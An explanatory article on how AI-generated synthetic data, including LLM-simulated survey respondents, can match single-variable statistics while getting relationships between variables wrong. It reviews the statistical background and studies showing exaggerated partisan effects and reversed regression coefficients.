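# Matching marginal statistics while getting relationships wrong in AI-generated data

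## What a marginal statistic is and what it leaves open

Synthetic data are records that a model generates for use in place of real ones. They include survey answers from respondents who do not exist, invented patient files, and example conversations for training a safety filter. Researchers use them where real data are expensive, private or scarce. They often check the synthetic data by comparing them with a real sample one variable at a time. If the average age, the share of women and the spread of incomes all match, the synthetic data look sound.

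Such a comparison leaves out how the variables are related. For instance, when political scientists used ChatGPT in place of American election survey respondents, the average answers were close to the real averages, but the relationships between variables often differed from those in the real data. Most uses of data depend on such relationships, including regressions, comparisons between two groups, classifiers that predict a label from features, and estimates of what a drug does.

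### Marginal, joint and conditional distributions

A variable's *marginal distribution* gives the frequency of each of its values, ignoring every other variable. Its mean and variance are *marginal statistics*. The *joint distribution* of several variables gives the frequency of each combination of their values. A *conditional distribution* gives the frequencies of one variable among cases that share some value of another, such as incomes among people over 60. Summing the joint distribution over the other variables gives each variable's marginal distribution, but the marginals do not determine the joint distribution, because many joint distributions have the same marginals. The *dependence structure* is everything in the joint distribution that the marginals do not determine.

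Suppose a survey asks people whether they own their home and whether they voted in the last local election, and half say yes to each question. Here are four populations that fit this description:

| Own and voted | Own only | Voted only | Neither | Turnout among owners | Turnout among others | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .40 | .10 | .10 | .40 | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| .475 | .025 | .025 | .475 | 95% | 5% | 0.9 |
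| .25 | .25 | .25 | .25 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| .10 | .40 | .40 | .10 | 20% | 80% | −0.6 |

With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, every variable in every row has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. If the first row is the real population and the other three come from generators, all three generators get a perfect score on a column-by-column comparison, even though one exaggerates the link between owning and voting, one erases it and one reverses it.

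*Correlation* measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. It equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For yes/no variables, the covariance is the share of cases with both properties minus the product of the two marginal shares, so the first row gives .40 − (.50 × .50) = .15, and dividing by .25 gives 0.6. A *regression coefficient* divides the same covariance by the variance of the predictor alone. It is the average difference in the outcome between cases one unit apart on the predictor. Here it is also 0.6, the gap between 80% and 20% turnout. *Variance explained*, or R squared, is the share of a variable's variance that other variables account for. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, which is 36% in the first row and 81% in the second.

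The same reversal can occur with continuous variables. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (Riasat, 2026) compares two pairs of standard normal variables, one correlated at ρ and the other at −ρ. All the marginals are identical, but the regression slope changes from ρ to −ρ. Riasat also proves that when the variances match, the error in the slope is exactly proportional to the distance between the two covariance matrices, so any difference between the matrices produces an error in the slope. Another result is that this distance can grow without limit while the marginals agree, but Riasat notes that this growth comes from scaling up the variance. The difference between two correlations can never exceed 2.

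### How much room the marginals leave

The four cell shares of a two-by-two table must sum to one, which leaves three free numbers. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, points out that the two marginals account for two of these and leave one for the association. Geenens measures the association by the odds ratio, which is the product of the two "agreeing" cells divided by the product of the two "disagreeing" cells. The odds ratios in the four populations above are 16, 361, 1 and 1/16. Together, the marginals and the odds ratio determine the whole table.

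The share of the joint distribution that the marginals fix shrinks quickly as variables are added. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible answer patterns, so their joint distribution has 1,023 free parameters. The marginals fix ten of these and the pairwise correlations fix another 45, which leaves 968 open.

Marginals do put some limits on how often two properties occur together. If a share *p* of cases has one property and a share *q* has another, the share with both must lie between max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*), known as the *Fréchet bounds*. For two properties at 50%, the bounds are 0 and 50%, which permits every correlation from −1 to 1. At 70% and 80%, the joint share must fall between 50% and 70%, and the correlation between about −0.33 and 0.76. The bounds hardly help with rare properties. Two properties that each occur in 1% of cases can occur together in anywhere from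 0 to 1% of cases, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Such combinations are often the reason for collecting the data. *Measuring the Dependency Gap* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of card fraud, where neither a new account nor a large transaction is remarkable, but the two together often are.

Abe Sklar's theorem, published in 1959, shows that any joint distribution consists of its marginals plus a function, called a *copula*, that joins them. Any set of marginals combined with any copula also gives a valid joint distribution. In symbols, F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y)), where F₁ and F₂ are the cumulative marginal distributions and C is the copula. Someone building a generator can therefore get every column right first and choose the copula afterwards, and a poor choice makes the relationships between columns wrong. The *Gaussian copula*, a common simple generator, sets these relationships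 with a correlation matrix. The marginals and copula separate cleanly only when every variable is continuous, which Geenens (2023), in *(Re-)reading Sklar (1959)*, thinks most users of the theorem overlook. In survey data with yes/no answers or five-point scales, many different copulas reproduce the same table, and the range of possible correlations depends on the marginals, as in the 70% and 80% case.

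### Why unlearned relationships tend to vanish

When only the marginals are known, a standard choice among the possible joint distributions is the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. Maximising entropy adds nothing beyond the stated facts. For fixed marginals, the variables are independent in the maximum-entropy distribution, an observation that *What does a random contingency table look like?* (2008) credits to I. J. Good in 1963. In the home-ownership example, the entropy is 2 bits when every cell holds .25, 1.72 bits at a correlation of 0.6 and 1.29 bits at 0.9. Loukas and Chung (2022), in *Categorical Distributions of Maximum Entropy under Marginal Constraints*, prove that a unique maximum exists for any consistent set of constraints, including constraints on pairs or larger groups of variables. Any association that the constraints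 neither state nor imply is absent from the solution, with an odds ratio of 1.

Loukas and Chung analyzed 392,454 visits to American emergency departments, of which 44,293 led to admission and 6,300 were critical, meaning that the patient went to intensive care or died in hospital. By definition, every critical patient was also admitted. A generator that drew the two columns independently would keep both totals but produce roughly 5,600 critical patients who were never admitted. The study also found that the best model depended on the sample size. With fewer than 20,000 records, a model of pairwise links came closest to the full data; from there up to about 340,000, a model that also included three-way links did better. A generator trained on a few hundred rows therefore has little chance of learning the three-way links.

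Maximum entropy is a rule for inference, though, and a trained generator need not follow it. Zhang studied two recent generators for tables and found that they partly lost the dependence between columns. One generator scored 0.607 on the Adult benchmark in a test where 0.5 means that a classifier cannot tell generated rows from real ones. A fresh sample of real rows scored 0.503. Faulty links between columns accounted for about 0.05 of the excess, and making the model sixteen times larger did not close the gap. By elimination, Zhang attributes the loss to a training objective that never scores combinations of columns directly, although an ideal, fully trained model would still recover them.

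Language models can also err in the opposite direction. They learn associations from text, such as the one between party and opinion, and when a prompt mentions the party they may apply the association more strongly than it holds among real people. A generator therefore naturally misses a relationship it has no information about, but may exaggerate one for which it has learned a stereotype.

### Differences between groups and within them

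Exaggeration matters most when one of the variables is group membership. The *law of total variance* divides the variance of any outcome into two parts:

total variance = variance between group means + average variance within groups.

Group membership explains the share of the total variance that lies between groups. If the total stays fixed, a generator that inflates the between-group variance must shrink the within-group variance by the same amount.

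An attitude score can have an overall mean of 0 and a variance of 1 whether two equal-sized groups differ on it slightly or substantially. If the group means are a distance *d* apart, each lies *d*/2 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is *d*²/4. If group membership explains 10% of the variance, *d* = 2√0.10 = 0.63, and the standard deviation within each group is √0.90 = 0.95. If membership explains 60%, *d* rises to 1.55 and the standard deviation within each group falls to 0.63.

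Assuming a bell curve within each group, about 25% of the lower group scores above the higher group's average in the first society, but fewer than 1% do in the second. A researcher who checked only the mean and variance could not tell the two societies apart. Checking the full marginal distribution might help here, because the second population has two humps, but it won't always. In the two-by-two table, the whole marginal distribution stayed the same while the variance explained went from 36% to 81%.

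### What even the joint distribution leaves open

If a generator gets the joint distribution exactly right, its data reproduce every *observational* relationship, meaning how variables occur together when no one intervenes. The joint distribution alone does not determine *causal* relationships, which concern what would happen if someone changed one of the variables.

Let X and Y be two standardised Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.6. One process that produces them draws X first and then sets Y = 0.6X + 0.8E, where E is independent standard normal noise. Another draws Y first and sets X = 0.6Y + 0.8E. Both give exactly the same joint distribution, and in both, cases with X one unit higher have Y 0.6 higher on average. Now raise X by one unit from outside. In the first process Y rises by 0.6. In the second Y does not move, because X was never among its causes. A third process, in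 which some unobserved factor drives both, fits the same data and also leaves Y where it was. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *Fuzzy Distribution Modeling for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation with Causality Preservation*, invoke the common cause principle here, by which every correlation reflects either a direct causal link or a shared factor. (A selective sample can create one too.)

Measuring a third variable can rule out some causal structures. If X affects Y only through Z, then X and Y are correlated, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same Z. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*. If X and Y instead affect Z separately, they are independent overall but become dependent once Z is held fixed. Data can distinguish these two structures, but not the chain from X to Z to Y from its reverse or from Z causing both X and Y, since all three imply the same conditional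 independences. Structures that share all their conditional independences form a *Markov equivalence class*. *TabStruct* (Jiang, Simidjievski and Jamnik, 2025) assesses generated tables at that level because methods for recovering the full set of causal directions from tabular data are still unreliable.

Estimates of treatment effects usually assume, among other things, that no unmeasured factor influences both who receives a treatment and how they fare. Amad, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving the Generation and Evaluation of Synthetic Data* that if real medical records violate this assumption, faithful synthetic records will almost surely violate it too.

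### Three ways of generating data

In *persona prompting*, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person (age, education, party and so on) and asks it to answer questions as that person. The result is one *synthetic respondent*. The researcher usually copies the descriptions from a real sample, so the marginals of these characteristics and the relationships among them are already correct. The model supplies the conditional distribution of answers given those characteristics.

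A *tabular generator* is a model trained on a real table to produce new rows like those in it. Examples include Gaussian copulas and several kinds of neural network, such as adversarial, diffusion and flow-matching models, and language models that treat a row as text. These generators learn from real examples of the joint distribution. When they fail to reproduce it, the likely reasons are too few rows, a model too simple for the pattern, or a training objective that rewards something else.

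The third method is prompting for labelled text. A developer asks a language model for, say, a thousand toxic comments and a thousand harmless ones, and trains a classifier on them. The marginal distribution of the label is exact because the developer chose it, but the model determines the length, topic, tone and vocabulary that go with each label. If its toxic comments are short and its harmless ones long, length will predict toxicity in the generated data, whether or not it does in other data.

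### Which checks detect which errors

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) groups the usual fidelity measures into marginal, pairwise and global ones. The common checks fall out as follows:

| Check | What it compares | Level | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column shape | Each column's distribution in real and generated data | Marginal | Every relationship |
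| Pairwise trend | Correlations or cross-tables of two columns | Two-variable joint | Links that involve three or more columns |
| Logistic detection | Whether a logistic regression can tell real rows from generated ones | Mostly marginal | Relationships between columns |
| Boosted-tree detection | The same, with a classifier built from decision trees | Joint | Causation |
| Train on synthetic, test on real | Accuracy on real cases of a predictor fitted to generated ones | Conditional distribution of one target | Links among the other columns |
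| Conditional-independence tests | Which variables are independent given which others | Joint, pattern only | The strength of a link, and directions within an equivalence class |

The usual statistics for comparing column shapes are the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) for numerical columns and the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between category shares) for categorical ones. *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) describes how SDMetrics, a widely used software package, combines these with a pairwise score that compares correlations for numerical columns and cross-tables for categorical ones. Pairwise scores can be high even when the relationships are badly wrong. Suppose similarity is one minus the total variation distance between cross-tables. Compared with the first population in the home-ownership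 example, the second scores 0.85, and the third, which has no relationship between the variables, still scores 0.70.

Pass marks have a similar weakness. The framework in *Beyond Marginals* (2026) accepts a table if every correlation is within 0.15 of the real one. A table could therefore pass with a correlation of 0.74 where the real one is 0.60, which raises the variance explained from 36% to 55%. The framework compares categorical columns by Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association but not its direction, so on that measure alone the reversed population in the example scores the same as the real one.

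Logistic detection is the most misleading entry because it seems to test whole rows. Hudovernik, Jurkovič and Štrumbelj (2024), in *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data*, shuffled each column of a real table separately, which keeps every marginal but destroys every link between columns. Logistic detection failed to distinguish the result from the original, while a boosted-tree classifier separated the two almost perfectly. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each column, and shuffling leaves every column's average unchanged, so no choice of weights helps. Zhang repeated the exercise on four datasets, resampling each column independently. The scrambled tables scored 0.978 to 0.998 on logistic detection, where 1 means indistinguishable from real data, but 0.69 to 0.79 on pairwise trends. Boosted trees separated them from real data at 0.956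 to 0.995, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is complete separation.

Pairwise checks can also miss relationships among three or more variables, as Zhang illustrates with the "exclusive or" rule. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and a third variable equals 1 when exactly one coin lands heads and 0 otherwise. Any two of the three variables are independent, so every pairwise measure of dependence is zero, yet any two of them determine the third.

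Training on synthetic data and testing on real data can detect a complete loss of dependence between columns, at least for the column being predicted. In Zhang's experiments, removing all links between columns cut the F1 score for the rarer class by 0.38 to 0.61. F1 runs from zero to one and balances missed cases against false alarms. Actual generators lost less dependence, and the size of that loss did not predict how well classifiers trained on their output performed. Jiang and colleagues add that the result depends heavily on which column is predicted, because the test concerns how features relate to that column and gives little weight to how they relate to one another.

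A single score for the entire joint distribution cannot safely replace these narrower checks. Amad and colleagues prove, for one common measure and a simplified setting, that the ratio of two generators' scores tends to 1 as the number of background variables grows, even when the generators model the treatment or the outcome differently. If a table has enough patient characteristics, they dominate the score, and an error in the relationship a doctor cares about barely changes it.

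## ChatGPT in place of American election survey respondents

The case for replacing survey respondents with a language model rested on relationships between variables from the start, as well as on averages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, the backgrounds of thousands of real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with theirs. They used the term *algorithmic fidelity* for how accurately a model mirrors the patterns that link ideas, attitudes and social background in human groups, and proposed four criteria for it:

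- *Social science Turing test*: people cannot tell the generated responses from human ones.
- *Backward continuity*: people who read a response can infer key facts about the background in the prompt.
- *Forward continuity*: the response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- *Pattern correspondence*: the responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

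The last criterion concerns how answers to different questions relate to each other. Argyle and colleagues tested it with the 2016 American National Election Study (ANES), a large academic survey of American voters. They gave GPT-3 a person's real answers to 11 questions and had it predict the answer to a twelfth. Using Cramér's V, they measured how strongly the predicted answers were associated with the 11 real ones, and compared this with the association when the twelfth answer was also real. The mean difference was 0.026. They concluded that researchers could confidently use GPT-3 to explore hypotheses about American politics before paying for human respondents.

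### Averages, spread and subgroups

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, ran a harder test of the idea using 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 waves of the ANES. They wrote a persona for each, giving the year and the person's age, sex, race, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics, then asked ChatGPT to answer as that person 30 times. The questions were *feeling thermometers*, on which respondents rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). ChatGPT rated 16 groups, producing about 3.6 million ratings. The ANES had human ratings for 11 of the groups, including the two parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims and Christians.

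Every synthetic mean fell within one standard deviation of the human mean, and the groups kept roughly the same order from coldest to warmest. But one standard deviation is a loose standard, because it measures how much individuals differ, and the uncertainty of an average over 7,530 people is about 87 times smaller. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) applied the stricter standard to the same synthetic answers. Confidence intervals computed as if the answers were real contained the human mean in only 3% of cases.

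According to the paper's *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), the synthetic ratings were on average only 40% as variable as the human ones. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, was set to 1, the highest setting that still gave usable output. Lower settings reduced the variation further.

Bisbee and colleagues found larger errors when they split the respondents by party and race. Subgroups' average ratings of the parties, liberals and conservatives were often off by 10 to 20 points, or half to one standard deviation of the human responses. Synthetic Democrats felt warmer toward liberals and colder toward conservatives than real Democrats do. Synthetic Republicans were similarly extreme, especially Black Republicans. The overall average looked accurate because errors in opposite directions largely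 cancelled out.

The party means were too far apart and the variation within each party was too small, so party explained too much of the variance. The total variance was also too small, so checking each column's spread would have caught part of the problem here.

### Regression coefficients

Political scientists usually want to know how opinions vary with one characteristic when the others are held fixed. Bisbee and colleagues tested this by pooling the human and synthetic ratings in a single regression:

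FT = α + γI + β·x + λ·(I × x) + ε

FT is the thermometer rating, x is the list of persona characteristics, and I is 0 for a human rating and 1 for a synthetic (ChatGPT) rating. The terms with I vanish for human ratings, so the coefficients are β for human ratings and β + λ for synthetic ones. Each λ is the difference between the synthetic coefficient and the human one, and the test is whether it differs significantly from zero. For example, if, other things equal, real Republicans rate the Democratic Party 30 points lower than real Democrats do, and synthetic Republicans rate it 45 points lower than synthetic Democrats do, then β is −30 and λ is −15.

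The paper reports 22 of these regressions, one for each of the 11 groups in each of the two years. Across them, 48% of the coefficients differed significantly between the two sources, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The sign was reversed in 32% of those cases, or about 15% of all coefficients. (The supplement puts the share that did not differ at 43%, which implies that 57% did.) With samples this large, some significant differences will be too small to matter, but a reversed sign can reverse a study's conclusion.

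Coefficients for ideology came closest to the human ones. Those for party had the right sign but tended to be too large, and those for age, race, sex and other demographic traits were much worse. Synthetic data also made weak predictors look important. Registered and unregistered respondents differed on only one of the 11 groups in the 2020 human data, and then only marginally, but they differed significantly on nine in the synthetic data.

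The supplement examines one reversal, involving age, in detail. Older Americans are on average colder toward the Democratic Party, and the synthetic data exaggerated this pattern. But older people are also more conservative and more often married, and both traits are associated with support for Republicans. When the regression controlled for such traits, age made no difference among real respondents in 2016, and in 2020 older people were, if anything, slightly warmer toward the Democrats. Among synthetic respondents, age still predicted colder feelings. Bisbee and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to encode partial correlations. The prompt already stated the person's ideology and marital status, but the model still applied the general association between age and party, in effect counting the influence of those traits twice.

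This also helps reconcile the result with GPT-3's earlier success, which was measured with Cramér's V. A model can do well on that pairwise measure and still get the relationship between two variables wrong once other variables are held fixed. The two studies also used different models and prompts, and the GPT-3 prompts included some of each person's real attitudes.

### What the errors do to a planned study

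Argyle and colleagues had recommended synthetic respondents for planning research, and a common planning task is to decide how many people to interview. A *power calculation* gives the number needed to detect an effect of a given size with a given probability. For a comparison with a fixed value at the usual 5% significance level, it is approximately

n = ((1.96 + z) × standard deviation / effect)²,

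where z is 0.84 for 80% power and 2.33 for 99%.

Bisbee and colleagues imagined a researcher who wants to test whether partisan hostility has grown since 2012. That year, partisans in the ANES rated their own party an average of 47.4 points above the other. The researcher needs estimates of how much the gap has grown and how much it varies between people, and could take both from the 2016 and 2020 ANES or from ChatGPT.

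| | Human data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the gap since 2012 | 7.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 | 16.1 |
| Respondents needed for 80% power | 129 | 16 |
| Respondents needed for 95% power | 212 | 25 |
| Respondents needed for 99% power | 299 | 35 |

At 99% power, the formula gives a required sample of (4.29 × 31.4 / 7.8)² ≈ 298 people for the human data. The synthetic figures give about 31, slightly below the published 35 because the approximation is rougher for small samples and the inputs are rounded. The inflated effect cuts the required sample by a factor of about 2.6, and the reduced spread cuts it by a further factor of 3.8. A researcher who trusted the synthetic data and interviewed 35 real people would expect to detect the growth in hostility 99% of the time, but would detect it about 30% of the time.

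### Changes in the prompt and over time

The results also depended on how the prompt described each person. A prompt with only political traits was almost as accurate as one with the full persona. When the prompt gave only demographic traits, errors rose sharply for the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. Changing "You are" to "I am" in an early version of the prompt reduced the exaggerated hostility between parties but increased the average error for most groups.

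The team ran one simple prompt in April, June and July 2023 to test whether the results were stable. The June ratings were close to those from April. OpenAI updated the model on June 25, and in July the coldest ratings were noticeably warmer. A line fitted to the July ratings against the April ones had a slope of 0.75, where perfect replication would give 1. Within each party, the April and July ratings were essentially uncorrelated, so the difference between parties was almost the only pattern that persisted.

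The drift changed what the study reported. An early draft's main finding was that ChatGPT exaggerated hostility toward the other side by a factor of about 6.5. Later runs reproduced this only inconsistently, and the authors moved it to the supplement.

The main model was GPT-3.5. The version used in the original analyses was available only until September 2023, so the specific numbers describe a discontinued version. A smaller run with GPT-4 in July 2023 showed no clear improvement, but that model is now old too.

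### Averages and subgroups in newer models

Much of the evidence on newer models comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of human panels and so benefits commercially if synthetic ones fail. Its reports describe their methods and include many of their favourable and unfavourable results. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) built personas from 1,500 American adults interviewed in June 2025 and put the same questions to several OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini did best, ahead of the newer o3 and GPT-5, and came within 4 points of the human percentages on average. It put approval of President Trump at 39%, compared with 42% in the survey.

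The average error for racial and age groups was 8 points, twice the overall figure. Among Black respondents, 70% disapproved of Trump, but the model put this at 85%. The model did worst on a zoning question that was newer than its training data. Real respondents preferred keeping local zoning rules to limiting them, by 43% to 28%, with 29% unsure. Synthetic respondents preferred limiting the rules by 59% to 41%, and none were unsure.

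Even averages are inaccurate across a wider range of topics. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, compared GPT-5.2 with 2,000 adults on 52 single-answer questions. The average error was 14.5 points, ranging from 12.1 on politics to 23.4 on health care. The model was within 4 points on some polarised questions, such as whether capitalism works for the average American, but 30 points off on people's experiences of inadequate medical care. A persona's party and past vote help predict answers to polarised questions but are little help in predicting experiences of medical care. Averages therefore tend to match on the well-documented partisan questions that researchers are most likely to use as a test.

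The direction of subgroup errors also varies. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error was 6.6 points overall but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The model moved every group toward an even split, the opposite of the exaggeration in the 2023 data. Either error can leave the average almost unchanged. Suppose there are equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support a policy. If a model gives 76% and 22%, overall support moves only from 50% to 49%. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely reduced the overall error, because a larger sample reduces random noise but not bias. In a review of 25 studies, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), some studies found synthetic answers faithful for some outcomes, while others reported distorted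 groups.

*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) supports the general finding about subgroups. It compared 18 models with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, another large American survey, and reports that the models performed poorly on subgroups and were severely sensitive to the wording of prompts.

### Relationships in newer models

Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots or Singing in Harmony?*, tested a population with little existing survey data. They surveyed 420 software developers and designers in Silicon Valley about ethics and politics at work, then used five AI systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to generate 420 responses each to the same questionnaire. The synthetic respondents had plausible ages, sexes and party preferences, but 74% of the real respondents said they would build a feature that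 restricts people's freedom if their company pressed them to, compared with roughly 30% of the synthetic ones.

The models also misrepresented how political views related to ethical concerns. Among real developers, centrists and the politically unaligned were the least concerned about ethical problems, while the far left and far right shared many criticisms of the industry. The models instead produced a conventional left–right divide with moderates as the sensible middle. Their answers were more like one another than like the human data, so a researcher who took agreement between models as confirmation would have been misled.

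Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, repeated the original GPT-3 test of pattern correspondence on 500 of the ANES respondents. The study used 66 combinations of model (GPT-5-mini and older ones), temperature, prompt style and background information. For each combination, Cummins correlated the full set of associations in the synthetic data with the set in the human data. Among the 53 combinations that gave enough usable answers, this correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The correlation for the original GPT-3 data was 0.72. All of these set-ups are defensible, so a researcher who tried only one could have reported either a success or a failure.

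A second experiment used two psychological scales, one measuring belief in a just world and the other racial preference. Among 85 real people, the scales had a correlation of 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45. Across 252 set-ups, the synthetic correlation covered a far wider range, from −0.40 to 0.78. The average over all set-ups was 0.21, close to the human value, but someone who runs only one set-up could get a very different result. The closest set-up gave 0.24, and raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed this to −0.18. Set-ups that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to be slightly worse at recovering the correlation between the scales.

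Cummins also chose the best set-up using half of the human respondents and tested it on the other half. For the two scales, the chosen set-up produced a correlation of 0.169 in the first half, close to the human value of 0.165, but −0.02 in the second half, where the human value was 0.357. On the ANES task, with 500 people instead of 85, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

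## Simulated people whose politics decide their answers

When ChatGPT simulated respondents to an American election survey, party explained too much of the variation in its answers. Newer models make the same error on subjects that have little to do with elections. Researchers call this *over-determination*, meaning that group membership, or the persona as a whole, determines a simulated person's answers more than it does a real person's.

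### A benchmark on two surveys

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) ran the same test on two surveys. They took 10 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers 63 countries in the version they used. For each question, they described about 100 real respondents to four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the person's answer, and another asked for the probability that the person would choose each option.

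Their *stereotyping index* compares how much of the variance in answers a trait explains among simulated and real people:

Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

Here η² (eta squared) is the share of variance that the trait explains. An index of 0 means the trait matters as much in the simulation as in reality, and a positive index means over-determination.

At the extreme, political views explain up to about 67% of the variance in confidence in banks in the models, compared with about 1.5% among real Americans. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, political views explain 60–69% in the models and about 10% among real people. Typical values are much smaller, with a median index between 0.03 and 0.10 on the GSS and between 0.03 and 0.14 on the WVS, excluding one set-up that mostly gave unusable output.

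Some of these smaller values may be partly an artefact, because η² tends to be too high in small samples. If 100 people fall into seven groups that do not differ, η² will still average about 0.06 by chance. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figure from thousands of people but the model's from about 100 per question. They repeated the analysis with Cramér's V, which showed a difference in the same direction but also tends to be too high in small samples. However, chance cannot explain a gap like the one for banks.

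The stereotyping was hard to see in the overall distribution of answers. When Sonnet 4.6 gave probabilities for the American questions, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers was only 0.017, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. But its median stereotyping index with the same prompt was 0.104, the highest of any set-up on that survey.

The models exaggerated the role of people's traits, yet predicted individual answers no more accurately than a simple baseline. Chen and colleagues built this baseline, a *demographic lookup*, from half of the real respondents. To predict an American's answer, it finds people with the same degree, race, sex and political views and returns their most common answer. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses degree and race alone, and failing that, the most common answer overall. The lookup got 58.9% of the American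 answers right. The best model equalled it, and a logistic regression on the traits in the prompt reached 62.2%. On the WVS, a similar lookup based on country, education and age got 38.8% right, compared with 17–25% for models giving single answers.

The benchmark also includes a *segment-targeting test*, which imitates how marketing teams commonly use synthetic respondents to find which group scores highest on an attitude and how far apart the groups are. For each question and trait, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of each group at the high end of the scale, then compared the simulated data with the real data on the top group and the widest gap. With single answers, Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong top group in 50% of the GSS cases and 72% of the WVS cases. Its median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS.

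Picking the wrong top group matters little when the real groups nearly tie, and the exact top country out of 63 is hard to identify. It is more serious when the simulation shows divisions that do not exist. In 28% of the WVS cases, the real groups differed by at most 10 percentage points while Sonnet's differed by at least 25. When the question was whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, answers differed across education levels by less than 5 points in reality and by 74 points in the simulation.

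### Unrelated opinions that move together

If simulated people answer each question according to their politics, their answers to unrelated questions will also be correlated. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured this with three American surveys. In one, a panel of 622 people answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most of them answered again ten days later. The others were the 2024 GSS and a survey about federal spending. Each persona listed a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology.

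Answers on different issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among humans. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. These are the results for the ten-day panel, as multiples of the human value:

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between different issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
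| Standard deviation within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model and the most capable of the three, was the most extreme on every measure. But it answered all of a persona's questions in one call, so its earlier answers could influence its later ones. The two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, answered each question separately. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether more capable models do worse. But the error can occur without shared context, since Qwen and Gemma made it too.

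The simulated public is much more consistent than real publics and resembles a population of ideologues. Bang and colleagues cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most people's opinions on different issues are only loosely connected and that consistent opinions are found mainly among the politically engaged.

Correcting the averages does not solve this. Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers to each question until their distribution exactly matched the human one. On the ten-day panel, the correlation between different issues fell only from 1.73 to 1.54 times the human level for Qwen, and from 2.80 to 2.43 times for Gemma. The adjustment works on one question at a time and keeps the personas in the same order on each. If the personas most in favour of climate regulation were also the most in favour of bank regulation, they still are after the adjustment.

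Matching the answers within each party removes the excess gap between parties, but it cannot add the missing disagreements among Democrats or among Republicans. After this correction, Gemma's answers on different issues were still about twice as correlated as human answers.

### The temperature trap

Another remedy is to make the answers more varied by raising the temperature, telling the model to avoid stereotypes, or adding a life story to the persona. Each can lower the correlations, but often for the wrong reason.

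Suppose each answer consists of a stable opinion plus random noise. *Test–retest reliability* is the correlation between a person's answers to the same question on two occasions, which here equals the share of the variance that comes from stable opinions. If two questions both have reliability R and the stable opinions behind them have a correlation of ρ, the answers have a correlation of

r = R × ρ.

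Suppose real people's stable opinions on two issues have a correlation of 0.25 and the reliability of their answers, R, is 0.7. Their answers then have a correlation of 0.175. If a model's stable opinions have a correlation of 0.5 and R is the same, the correlation between its answers is 0.35, twice the human value. Adding noise until R falls to 0.35 lowers that correlation to 0.175, which matches the human value. But the simulated people's stable opinions still have a correlation of 0.5, and their answers are now less consistent than real people's.

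Something close to this happened with Qwen on the ten-day panel. Bang and colleagues measured correlation error as the overall distance between the simulated and human correlation matrices. Two samples of real people scored 1.10 on this measure. After calibration within parties, plain personas scored 1.65 and had 52% of human reliability. Raising the temperature reduced the error to 1.48 but cut reliability to 34%. Across all the remedies, reliability ranged from 33% to 59% of the human level. When the researchers made four of these persona types answer about as consistently as people do, their errors rose to between 2.24 and 2.54.

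Low reliability would mislead anyone simulating a survey with repeated interviews. Over the ten days, real respondents switched sides on a question in 8.1% of cases. With the usual remedies, Qwen's personas switched in 15–18% of cases, which would look like a change in public opinion.

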